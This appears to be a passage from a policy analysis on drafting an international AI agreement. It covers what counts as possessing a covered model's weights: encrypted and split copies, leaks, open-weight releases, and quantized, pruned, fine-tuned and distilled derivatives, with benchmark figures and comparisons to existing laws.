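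- Nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo.

Under a companion provision, anyone who passes on the decryption key, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same permission as they would to send the technology itself. The AI Diffusion Rule classed weights as technology, so the encryption exemption would probably have applied to them.

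That is a sensible model for a treaty. Under it, a firm that holds encrypted files but has no way to read them does not possess R, and giving someone the key counts as giving them the model. The drafter should keep the third condition in some form, because encrypted files in an unfriendly state are safe only until someone steals the key, forces an employee to hand it over or finds a weakness in the encryption. The laboratory can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but not copies that someone else has already saved.

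Whether a firm that stores encrypted weights possesses them depends largely on who keeps the key. Cloud storage services commonly encrypt customers' files by default and manage the keys themselves. If the firm in B does this, it can read R whenever it likes, so it should count as possessing R even if its contract calls the files "encrypted". If the laboratory encrypts the files first and keeps the key in A, the firm has only scrambled data. The definition should therefore cover anyone who has the files and can obtain the key, even if the two are kept on different machines. A firm that also runs R may still possess it even if the stored files are encrypted, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights.

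### Weights split among three states

If three governments each took a third of R, about 667 GB, none would have a complete copy or be able to run the model alone. If the test for possession were whether a state holds "the weights", no state would count as a possessor.

Together, though, the three could run R without assembling it. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. The first state could compute the early layers, send the intermediate numbers to the second, and so on. These might take up a few tens of kilobytes per token, which an ordinary internet connection handles easily. If each of the three transfers took 50 milliseconds, the delays would limit a single user to fewer than seven tokens a second. That is slow but usable, and the machines could work on many other requests while they waited.

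Splitting the key is neater. Each state stores the complete encrypted model, and the three divide the 32-byte key so that it takes all of them to recover it. They can do this by choosing two random strings of 32 bytes, S₁ and S₂, and calculating the third as

S₃ = K ⊕ S₁ ⊕ S₂,

where K is the key and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Combining all three shares in the same way gives back K. Any two of them reveal nothing about it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method, in which any chosen number of shares, such as two out of three, is enough.

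Weapons law has a precedent for objects held in pieces. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, munitions and certain equipment, "together or separately", so a state cannot avoid the definition by keeping the shells in one depot and the chemicals in another. Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act treats people who act jointly as one person for the purpose of deciding who controls a document. MIRI's draft likewise adds up chips in different places if they work on jobs together.

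Using the phrase "together or separately" without a limit would go too far, because it would make a single layer of R, or even one number from it, a covered item. A better rule would count a part if the holder has an arrangement with others to combine or jointly run the parts. That rule would not cover a state that holds most of a model and has no partners, though such a state might be able to train replacements for the missing layers for less than the cost of a new model. The drafter may therefore also want to count any part that exceeds a fixed share of the weights, perhaps half, regardless of any arrangement.

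There is a case for allowing some splits. Three governments that distrust one another might agree to keep R for emergencies, with a key they can only use together. The agreement should be able to approve this kind of safeguard. But an undeclared split would have little purpose except to avoid the rule.

### Backups, caches and stolen copies

Some copies are also kept unintentionally. A company's backup system saves whatever is on its disks each night. Content delivery networks keep temporary copies, or *caches*, of popular files close to users. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is, leaving the data in place until something overwrites it.

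English courts have dealt with similar facts in cases about child abuse images. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court held that a man did not possess pictures that his browser had cached without his knowledge. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered pictures that a defendant had deleted and could not recover without special software. It decided that someone who cannot retrieve an image no longer has custody or control of it. Under that test, possession depends on the particular holder's ability to retrieve the image, which may differ between people.

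This approach would be lenient towards a frontier laboratory. If the laboratory deleted R, an engineer there could probably recover files that an ordinary computer user could not, so a court should expect more of it. A ministry would have technical staff too. For organisations, it would be simpler to count any copy they could recover with reasonable effort, and always to count backups, since they are made to be recovered.

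Backups also make immediate deletion difficult. To protect against extortion by hackers, some systems block all erasure before a set date, even by an administrator. If the backups are encrypted, the owner can instead destroy every copy of the key, which makes the files useless at once. It is harder for an inspector to confirm that every copy is gone. The agreement could accept key destruction as a temporary measure until the set date passes.

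The holding test works best for stolen copies. A thief who has the weights possesses them, whether or not the laboratory still owns them. Leaks have already occurred. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked a quantized version of a Mistral model. Both leaks seem to have come through people who had received the weights lawfully, so a treaty that addresses only hacking would miss this route.

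Someone who finds R in an unsolicited message should have time to report and delete it, as in the British Act. A government that buys a stolen copy should have no such defence, even if it says it only wants to study the threat. The laboratory should also have to report the theft. It will be reluctant, because a report is embarrassing and may bring penalties. A treaty that punished every victim of theft as if it had given the model away would make laboratories even less willing to report.

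### When anyone can download the weights

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Suppose the laboratory in A publishes R's weights. Downloading them takes about 44 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Under a pure holding test, every student who finishes the download possesses a covered model, although almost none of them has the 25 or more H100s needed just to load it.

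The same test also covers Hugging Face, the best-known model-sharing site, and every university and company that keeps its own copy. On peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, downloaders pass pieces of the files directly to each other, so there is no central site to order to shut down. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded one billion times. That figure counts downloads rather than people, but no inspectorate could visit even a small fraction of the holders.

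Exempting published weights, as the United States did, is the easiest solution. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. On that evidence, the exemption gave up little control. The Bureau also valued what small companies and independent safety researchers could do with open models.

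The Bureau of Industry and Security presented this view as provisional and said the government would keep monitoring the risks from open models. The exemption has much greater drawbacks if open models come close to matching closed ones.

If open models trailed closed ones by only three months, a treaty that copied the American exemptions would cover each new closed model for about that long. An open model of similar ability would then appear, and the closed model would become exempt too, because the rule excludes any model no better than the best published one.

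An unlimited exemption would also reward publication, because the laboratory would need permission to send R to one ministry but not to release it to the whole world. A cutoff date would fix much of this. Models that anyone could already download when the agreement was signed would stay exempt, which accepts MIRI's point that stopping people from using them is infeasible. Publishing a covered model after that date would count as giving it to everyone. The agreement should also state that a leak is not publication. Otherwise, C could make its copy lawful by arranging for someone to post the files.

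### Knowledge, scale and time to delete

A cutoff date does not say what to do about the downloaders if someone publishes R anyway. The drafter can narrow the holding test by requiring knowledge, intent or enough chips to run the model. Here is who would remain in breach:

| What the rule requires | Student with R on a drive | File-sharing site | Ministry in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
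| Holding them, and knowing or having cause to suspect what they are | Almost always | Once it notices or receives a warning | Yes |
| Holding them with intent to cause harm | Rarely | Rarely | Only with proof of its plans |
| Holding them, with enough chips to run R | No | Only if it also has the chips | Yes |

A knowledge requirement is fair to hosts but does little about people who download R. They download it because they want that particular model, so they can hardly claim not to know what it is. They might not know that an agreement covers it, but a public list of covered models would solve that. The requirement is more useful for renamed files and for companies that store data they never look at. Governments should not be able to rely on it in the same way, because a state could protect itself by choosing not to ask what its agencies have. A duty to make reasonable inquiries would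 suit governments better.

If the definition of possession required intent to misuse the model, it would excuse nearly everyone. The Budapest Convention can require intent because an ordinary criminal court can examine what a hacker planned to do with a tool. C's ministry will say that it wants R for medical research, and this may be true. The danger of a general-purpose model is that a new minister could use the same files for a different purpose.

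Limiting the rule to holders with enough chips spares students from inspection and fits the chip monitoring that MIRI proposes. It is also the easiest limit to evade, since C could store R in one ministry and put the chips in another, or keep the files and rent chips later. The drafter should therefore add up everything the state controls and include computing capacity that a holder could rent at short notice. Even then, individuals could legally keep copies, and C could obtain one from any of them. The Budapest Convention's minimum number of items would not help, because one copy of R is as useful as fifty.

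An agreement could instead place a lighter duty on small holders. They would not be criminally liable for keeping R, but they would be banned from passing it on and would have to delete it when an authority asks. Many copies would remain on private drives, but governments could concentrate on the few holders who can run the model and the sites that supply it to others.

A single deadline for everybody to remove or declare copies would be too long for a public download page and too short for a company's archive. Erasing a file takes minutes, but finding every copy in a large organisation may take weeks, and some backups cannot be deleted until a set date. A file-sharing site could remove R within a day or two of a warning. A laboratory might have 30 days to declare its copies, the period that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for weapons, and several months to clear its backups. The British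 phrase "unreasonable time" is too vague for governments that already suspect each other of cheating.

Any delay also gives a dishonest holder time to make another copy. The ban on copying and sharing should therefore start on the first day, well before the deadline for deletion.

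## Quantized, pruned and otherwise compressed copies

The firm in D has a copy of R that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed file looks nothing like the laboratory's, although the copy's answers may be almost as good. The firm could therefore delete every file that matches one of the laboratory's and still have a working model. Firms routinely compress models, mostly to save money on chips. A drafter has to decide when a smaller copy stops being the covered model, and that depends largely on how much ability the copy keeps.

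### Rounding the weights

To quantize a model, an engineer picks a step size, divides each weight by it and stores the nearest whole number. To run the model, the chips multiply the stored numbers by the step again. With a step of 0.2, four weights come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored as | Read back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4.1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| −0.31 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.4 |
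| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.40 | −7 | −7 | −1.4 |

There are sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7, so 4 bits are enough for each. Rounding turns any weight between −0.5 and −0.3 into −2, and nobody can recover the original value from the file.

With fewer bits, the step has to be larger. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual formula for *b* bits:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1).

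If the weights run from −1.4 to 1.4, the step between adjacent values is about 0.19 at 4 bits, 0.4 at 3 bits and 0.93 at 2 bits, where only four values remain. Engineers reduce the rounding error by giving each small group of weights its own step. Better methods also run sample text through the model first to find the rounding errors that would change its output most.

The size of the file follows directly:

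size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

R has a trillion weights, so it takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight, 1,000 GB at 8, 500 GB at 4 and 250 GB at 2.

Real files are somewhat larger, because they also store the steps and because engineers usually leave the most sensitive parts at 16 bits. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models store most weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which every 32 weights share a scaling factor, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) put Kimi K2 Thinking, a 4-bit model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 594 GB. D's copy of R would probably be closer to 594 GB than to 500 GB.

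### Removing weights, and packing them without loss

*Pruning* makes a model smaller by removing weights. An engineer can prune individual weights by setting those with the least effect to zero, but this saves space only if the file omits the zeros. Suppose half of R's weights are zero and the file uses one extra bit per weight to mark which ones it stores. The file then averages 0.5 × 16 + 1 = 9 bits per weight and takes up 1,125 GB.

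Removing whole blocks of weights is simpler and also reduces the hardware needed to run the model. Most large models are now *mixtures of experts*. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. The chips have to hold all the experts, even though each token uses only a few. In Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the experts account for 116 billion of the 122 billion weights, according to *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). Removing half the experts shrinks the model from about 240 GB to 125 GB.

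The obvious method is to remove the experts that the router picks least often. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, found that this often wrecks the model, because a specialist may be rare and still essential. They score each expert *j* by

S = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖, over the tokens x that the router sends to expert *j*,

where f(x) is the expert's output, ‖f(x)‖ is the size of that output and g(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The experts with the lowest scores go. Tseng and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of experts that tend to work together, since removing one can also spoil what the other does. Neither method involves any further training. Someone with R's weights would need only sample text and enough chips to run it.

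*Lossless compression* leaves every weight unchanged, like zipping a document. The usual 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough magnitude) and seven for the remaining digits. Most weights have similar magnitudes, so the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information, and *ZipServ* (2026) calculates that a file can shrink by a factor of about 1.5 at most. For R, that means roughly 1,325 GB. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes DFloat11, a method that reduces a model to about 70 percent of its original size with identical outputs. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) extends the approach to 8-bit weights. Lossless compression saves much less after heavy quantization because low-bit weights no longer have an eight-bit exponent to compress, as *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains.

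A losslessly compressed copy of R is clearly the same model. Quantized and pruned copies are harder to classify because their behavior differs from R's, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely.

### What survives at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. They call a drop in accuracy of up to 1 percent lossless and a drop of 3 percent or more risky. By that standard, 4-bit weights were close to lossless and 3-bit weights were risky. Their smallest model averaged 48.7 percent across five tests at 16 bits, 47.4 percent at 4 bits and 38.1 percent at 3 bits, using the best rounding method at each width. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on the hardest problems as on easy ones.

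Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, ran similar tests on newer models. The results below are for two Qwen3 models on AIME25 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Scores are in percent, and each range runs from the worst to the best of three to five rounding methods.

| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
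|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, AIME25 | 86.7 | 83.3–86.7 | 63.3–83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA Diamond | 71 | 70–74 | 64–74 |
| Qwen3-30B, MBPP | 89 | 85–93 | 65–84 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME25 | 76.7 | 50.0–80.0 | 20.0–63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 70 | 58–68 | 44–54 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 92 | 65–94 | 41–91 |

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points, and the small gains at 4 bits are probably noise. The drop at 3 bits is too large to be noise, and it varies widely by method. At 3 bits, the larger model scored 83.3 on AIME25 under one method and 63.3 under another. The larger model tolerated compression better throughout, which suggests but does not prove that a trillion-weight model like R would do well at 4 bits.

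The damaged models also tended to write longer answers. At 3 bits, two of the methods made Qwen3-4B use nearly four times as many tokens on average. D's firm would therefore need more computing time.

Rounding a finished model's weights to 2 bits usually ruins it. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 4.8 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after such rounding. It scored 78.3 percent at 2 bits after *quantization-aware training*, which prepares a model for the rounding. As *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains, during training the program rounds the weights each time the model computes an output. It then adjusts the underlying unrounded weights as if the rounding had not happened, because rounding gives no useful signal about which way to adjust them. Over time the model settles on weights that still work once rounded.

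Even copies compressed to about one bit per weight can retain some ability. *ThinkBit* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model of roughly eight billion weights stored in a 1.16 GB file. The model scored 71.8 on MATH-500 but only 12.6 on the harder AIME problems.

A treaty cannot safely exempt copies compressed below, say, 3 bits per weight, because whether such a copy is useless depends on the compression method, and these methods are improving.

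### Models released in 4-bit form

For some important models, the 4-bit file is the main one. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking for 4-bit use, and all the test results in its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, are at that precision. They include 94.5 percent on AIME25 and 71.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Moonshot also says the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without losing track of its goal.

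Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and also comes in 4-bit form. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show that a 4-bit model can compete with the best closed models of its time on long agent tasks, so 4-bit precision alone is not a reason to dismiss a copy as weak. They don't show how K3 would have scored at 16 bits.

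No fuller original of K3 is public. In *BF16 when?*, a discussion on the model's download page, a user asks for the 16-bit version and others answer that none exists. The laboratory may still have one privately. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Moonshot kept the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, at full precision while training it for 4-bit use.

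If the agreement lists K3's published file as the covered model and adds "anything computed from it", the definition misses any unrounded weights in the laboratory's archive, because the published file was computed from them. The definition should cover both the rounded and the unrounded weights.

### Which abilities survive pruning

Lasby and colleagues pruned Kimi-K2-Instruct, an earlier trillion-weight model already stored at 4 bits per weight, and Qwen3-Coder-480B, an Alibaba programming model. They did not retrain either model afterwards. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The tool-use test checks whether a model can call the right software functions over several rounds of conversation. The last test for each model averages several multiple-choice exams. Scores are in percent.

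| Model and test | All experts | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Kimi-K2, LiveCodeBench | 43.4 | 44.0 | 42.9 |
| Kimi-K2, tool use over several rounds | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 43.1 | 41.6 | 41.5 |
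| Qwen3-Coder, tool use over several rounds | 38.0 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, multiple choice | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |

Kimi-K2 fixed bugs as well as before after half its experts were removed, but its score on tool use fell by more than half. Performance also depended heavily on how the experts to remove were chosen. When Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter of Kimi-K2's experts based only on how often they were used, the model scored zero on SWE-bench Verified.

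The sample text also matters. When the researchers removed half the experts from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, using code as the sample, its coding average fell from 55.8 to 54.1. With ordinary web text, it fell to 21.7. Whoever prunes a model therefore chooses which abilities to keep. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deliberately pruned two smaller models, Qwen3.6-35B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, to keep their coding ability. Removing half the experts caused no detectable loss on the main coding test, and nearly all the damage was to abilities outside coding. A firm that wanted R only for hacking could presumably prune it for that purpose.

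Tseng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, lost some abilities sooner than others as they removed its experts. Removing a quarter of them lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 58.7 to 55.6, but lowered its score on PopQA, a test of factual trivia, from 30.2 to 8.5. The coding score fell further as they removed more experts, to 49.8 at 30 percent, 37.0 at 40 percent and 35.1 at half.

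Other models become unusable at different levels of pruning. *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion weights, became unusable under every method compared when only a quarter of its experts remained. The paper concludes that each model's tolerance has to be measured separately.

Retraining can undo much of the damage from pruning. *TAP* (2026) reports that existing pruning methods did badly on models trained as agents, and it combines pruning with a short round of retraining. This method removed 60 percent of the channels in the feed-forward blocks (the part that a mixture of experts divides into experts) of agents with seven billion weights. The agents kept 99.2 percent of their original success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 88.0 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both tests are narrow,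 so a small agent that still does well on them may have lost many other abilities.

### From 25 chips to one server

Compression matters to chip limits because the weights must fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 GB:

| Bits per weight | Size of R | H100s needed to hold the weights | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |
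| 2 | 250 GB | 4 | 1 |

At 16 bits, R fills 25 chips, leaving no room for the intermediate results that a model stores during each conversation. At 4 bits, it fits in a single 640 GB server with 140 GB to spare. A more realistic file of 594 GB would leave only 46 GB, which is tight, but a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB.

In the version on the book's website, MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents doesn't account for memory. The November 2025 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. That limit covers any cluster with enough accelerator memory to hold R at 16 bits, and would just cover one that could hold R only at the theoretical limit of lossless compression.

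It doesn't cover R at 8 bits, which fits in two H100 servers, exactly the limit. At 4 bits, D's firm needs half the permitted chips. MIRI's 2025 price estimate puts the cost of that half at around $250,000, a quarter of the price of the servers that run R at 16 bits.

The same thing happens with a real model, Kimi K3. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports a user running it with 102.75 GB of weights on each of 16 chips, or 1,644 GB in total, which puts the cluster above MIRI's memory limit. Someone else has published a smaller version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, with instructions for running it on eight chips. By the size formula, its weights are about 875 GB, well below the limit.

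MIRI could lower the memory limit, but it would have to drop far, to under 500 GB, to cover R at 4 bits. The programmer Simon Willison relays a report of Kimi K2 Thinking running at about 15 tokens a second on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB each. MIRI wants the limit high enough that ordinary people do not break it by accident, and just one of those desktop computers would exceed 500 GB. D's firm could also get under the new limit by quantizing R to 2 bits, if it accepted some loss of ability.

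MIRI chose the memory limit to stop people from training models across many small clusters, and its draft allows the use of existing models, so missing a compressed copy is not a failure by the draft's own standards. But a compressed copy needs so few chips that chip controls may not detect it, which weakens the case for relying on those controls to make hidden copies useless. An agreement therefore has to rely more on its definition of the model.

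### Four tests for "the same model"

The strictest test is whether two files are *identical*. Inspectors can check this quickly with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from every bit of a file. It never leads inspectors to accuse someone who holds a different model, but it is very easy to evade. Changing one bit of one weight produces a different hash, and so does lossless compression or saving the weights in another format. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by a user called hudabey, offers K3 in a different file type with its 4-bit weights preserved exactly, and that conversion alone would put K3 outside the definition. Hashes are useful for finding known copies on a file-sharing site, but not for deciding who possesses R.

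The drafter could instead cover any file *computed from* covered weights, directly or through other copies. This would cover D's 4-bit version, a pruned version and any further compression of either. It would also prevent the laboratory in A from making a 4-bit copy, deleting the 16-bit original and claiming that it no longer has R. The American AI Diffusion Rule partly did this by explicitly mentioning quantization.

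Read literally, though, "computed from" covers too much. A chart showing the average weight in each layer of R is computed from R's weights, and so is a 2-bit copy that can no longer do arithmetic. The agreement can exclude the chart by covering only files that can run as a model or that someone can turn back into one. By the same test, a pruned copy that runs on its own should count however few of R's weights it has left. A rule for fragments that counts only holders of more than half the weights would miss a version of R with 60 percent of its experts removed, even if it worked well for its owner's purposes.

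The other difficulty is that D's firm may deny that its file came from R, and the inspectors would then need technical evidence that it did. Further-trained copies also count as computed from R under this wording, which the drafter may or may not want.

*Retained ability* is closer to what the agreement is meant to control. A copy would count if it scored above a set level, perhaps 90 percent of R's own result. But with half its experts removed, Kimi-K2 scored 104 percent of its original result on SWE-bench Verified, 82 percent on multiple choice and 46 percent on tool use. Whether it counts as "the same model" therefore depends on which test the agreement names, and a firm that knows the test can prune away that ability and keep the others. Adding more tests helps, but a damaged copy could still fail an inspection and recover after a few days of retraining. An ability test also requires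 the holder to let inspectors run the model. If the agreement sets an absolute level and ignores where the model came from, it also covers independent models that are as good as R. A drafter might want that, but the rule would then limit capability in general rather than define a copy.

*Size* is the easiest property to check and the least informative. If the limit is 1,500 GB, quantizing R to 8 bits brings it under. Converting a model to a larger format can also push it over the limit without making it any better. Kimi K2 Thinking's model card, for example, has instructions for unpacking its 4-bit weights into a 16-bit format, which makes the file several times larger. Counting weights instead of bytes removes both problems, but pruning reduces the count, and an old, weak model may have more weights than a good new one.

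Applied to a few cases, with R assumed to be a mixture of experts, the tests give these answers:

| Test | D's 4-bit copy | R with half its experts removed | A 2-bit copy that no longer works | An unrelated model as good as R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical file | No | No | No | No |
| Computed from R's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 90% of R's ability | Very probably | Depends on the test | No | Yes, if origin is irrelevant |
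| At least 1,500 GB | No | No | No | Only if it is large enough |

The best starting point is to classify a copy by its origin and allow exemptions based on its abilities. D's firm would possess R as soon as it held the 4-bit copy, and D's government would have the same duties for it as for a full set of the weights. A holder who believed that a copy was worthless could ask the agreement's technical body to exempt it. The body would try to repair the copy before testing it, and would focus on the abilities that made R a covered model. The holder would have to prove the case, since the holder knows how the copy was made and has the chips to run it.

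D will object that its firm has a cheaper and somewhat worse product than the laboratory does, and should have lighter duties. This argument has some merit for a copy that has clearly lost the abilities that worried the negotiators, but it is weak for a 4-bit copy. On the published evidence, a 4-bit copy may score within a point or two of the original on most tests, and it is easier to hide and cheaper to run.

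## Fine-tuned and distilled models

Compression produces a smaller version of the same model. Fine-tuning deliberately changes how a model behaves, and distillation uses a model's outputs to train a new one that contains none of the original weights. The drafters must decide which of these derivatives still count as the covered model, and whether models derived from them count too.

### What each method takes from the original

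Fine-tuning starts from a complete set of weights. If C's ministry trains R further on its own documents, the program changes nearly all of the trillion weights, most of them only slightly, and saves a new 2,000 GB file that runs without the old one. The new model retains nearly everything R learned.

A cheaper method is to train an *adapter*. R's weights sit in large grids, and the engineer leaves each grid W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product the program adds to it:

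W′ = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 weights, 1/256 as many. At that ratio, an adapter for all of R would be a file of about 8 GB, and it would be useless to anyone without R.

A file of weight differences works the same way. In 2023 the makers of Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, could not share LLaMA's weights under Meta's licence, so they published the difference between each Vicuna weight and the matching LLaMA weight. Users who had LLaMA's weights added the differences to them to get Vicuna.

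*Merging* combines two models by averaging their weights, sometimes counting one model more heavily than the other. It usually works only if both models come from the same original, because otherwise weights in the same position have unrelated functions. Making the merged model requires both sets of weights, but anyone with the merged weights can run it without the other two sets.

Distillation doesn't require the original weights. The technique dates back at least to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate. Suppose R gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next token and "Lyon" 0.05. R's own laboratory can train a smaller model to match the full list of probabilities. An outsider with API access often sees only the token R outputs, and trains the smaller model to predict that. The outsider can also have R grade the smaller model's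 answers and reward the good ones, so that R's grades shape the new model even though the training data contains none of R's own answers.

| Method | Needs R's weights to make? | Needs them to run? | What is left of R's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No | Nearly all, slightly shifted |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes | None in the adapter file |
| Merging | Yes | No | A share of each weight |
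| Distillation | No, only R's outputs | No | None |

To put numbers on the firm in E, suppose it started with an open-weight model of 100 billion weights, which someone else had trained on 10 trillion tokens. It then bought five million answers of 1,000 tokens each from R and trained the model on them once:

| Step | Computation |
|---|---|
| Training the open-weight model | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Generating R's answers | 1 × 10²² FLOP |
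| Training on those answers | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000. The training would take about 2,100 H100-hours, which would cost about $4,000 at $2 an hour. The run is too small to require reporting under MIRI's limits.

### A computation limit for fine-tuned copies

California's legislature tried to list the descendants of a covered model in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy, a "covered model derivative" is any of these:

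- "an unmodified copy of a covered model";
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million;
- a copy "combined with other software".

A fine-tuned model that exceeded both figures became a covered model in its own right, and whoever fine-tuned it became its developer. The list includes only copies, so it doesn't include E's model.

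Read literally, the list also leaves out nearly all ordinary fine-tuned models, because a fine-tuned copy counts only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for training R on more than a trillion extra tokens. This looks like a drafting error, but it would be serious in a treaty, because C's ministry could train R for an afternoon and no longer hold a covered model or a derivative.

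Under an earlier draft of SB 1047, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of a baseline amount of computing power, as Zvi Mowshowitz shows in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

The European Union also uses a proportion, but to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "provider" too, with duties under the AI Act. The sign, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is extra training compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". For R, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for almost seven trillion more tokens. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model in the Act's highest-risk class is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

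At the time, the European Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as "exceptional circumstances" and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The California and EU limits both determine who must do the safety work on a modified model. That suits product regulation, because someone who adds a little training should not have to document the whole model. A possession rule has to determine whether the holder still has something the agreement limits, and neither a minimum nor a maximum amount of fine-tuning makes sense for that purpose. A minimum would exempt the model the ministry fine-tuned for an afternoon, and a maximum would exempt the most heavily fine-tuned copies of R, even though they have taken more computation than R did. The EU avoids the second problem because the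 Commission presumes that a new model is in the highest-risk class if the original is in that class and the modifier becomes a provider.

A fine-tuned copy of R should count however much training went into it, and so should a fine-tuned copy of that copy. Each person in the chain started with a covered file, so it is not unfair to extend the duty to the next one. The AI Diffusion Rule treated weights that received further training abroad similarly. If the extra training has ruined the abilities that made R a covered model, the holder can ask for the same exemption as the holder of a badly compressed copy.

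Merged models can follow the same rule. Merging usually requires models that share a common original, so even if a merged model is only 1 percent R, the other 99 percent would normally come from R too. Holding only an adapter should not count as possession, because an adapter cannot run without the model it modifies. The agreement could still ban supplying adapters that remove R's safeguards, without treating the supplier as a possessor.

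Many laboratories also let customers fine-tune a model through an API but keep the altered weights on their own machines. The European Commission suggests that an important factor in deciding who modified the model may be "who has the control over the model's weights". If control of the weights also decided possession, a business in F that pays for a custom version of R would possess neither version.

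### New York's rule on distilled models

New York's legislature went further than California's when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made "by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a cost above $5 million. It defines *knowledge distillation* as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model" to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

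This definition at least describes what E's firm did, but the firm would still escape it. The definition counts only the cost of the final training run, which was $4,000. The firm could also argue that its model is not equivalent to R. A firm that used R only as a grader could say it had used reinforcement learning, not supervised learning, and one that trained a larger model on R's answers would not have a "smaller" model. The Act also covers only one generation of distillation, so it would not cover a model distilled from E's model even if it covered E's model.

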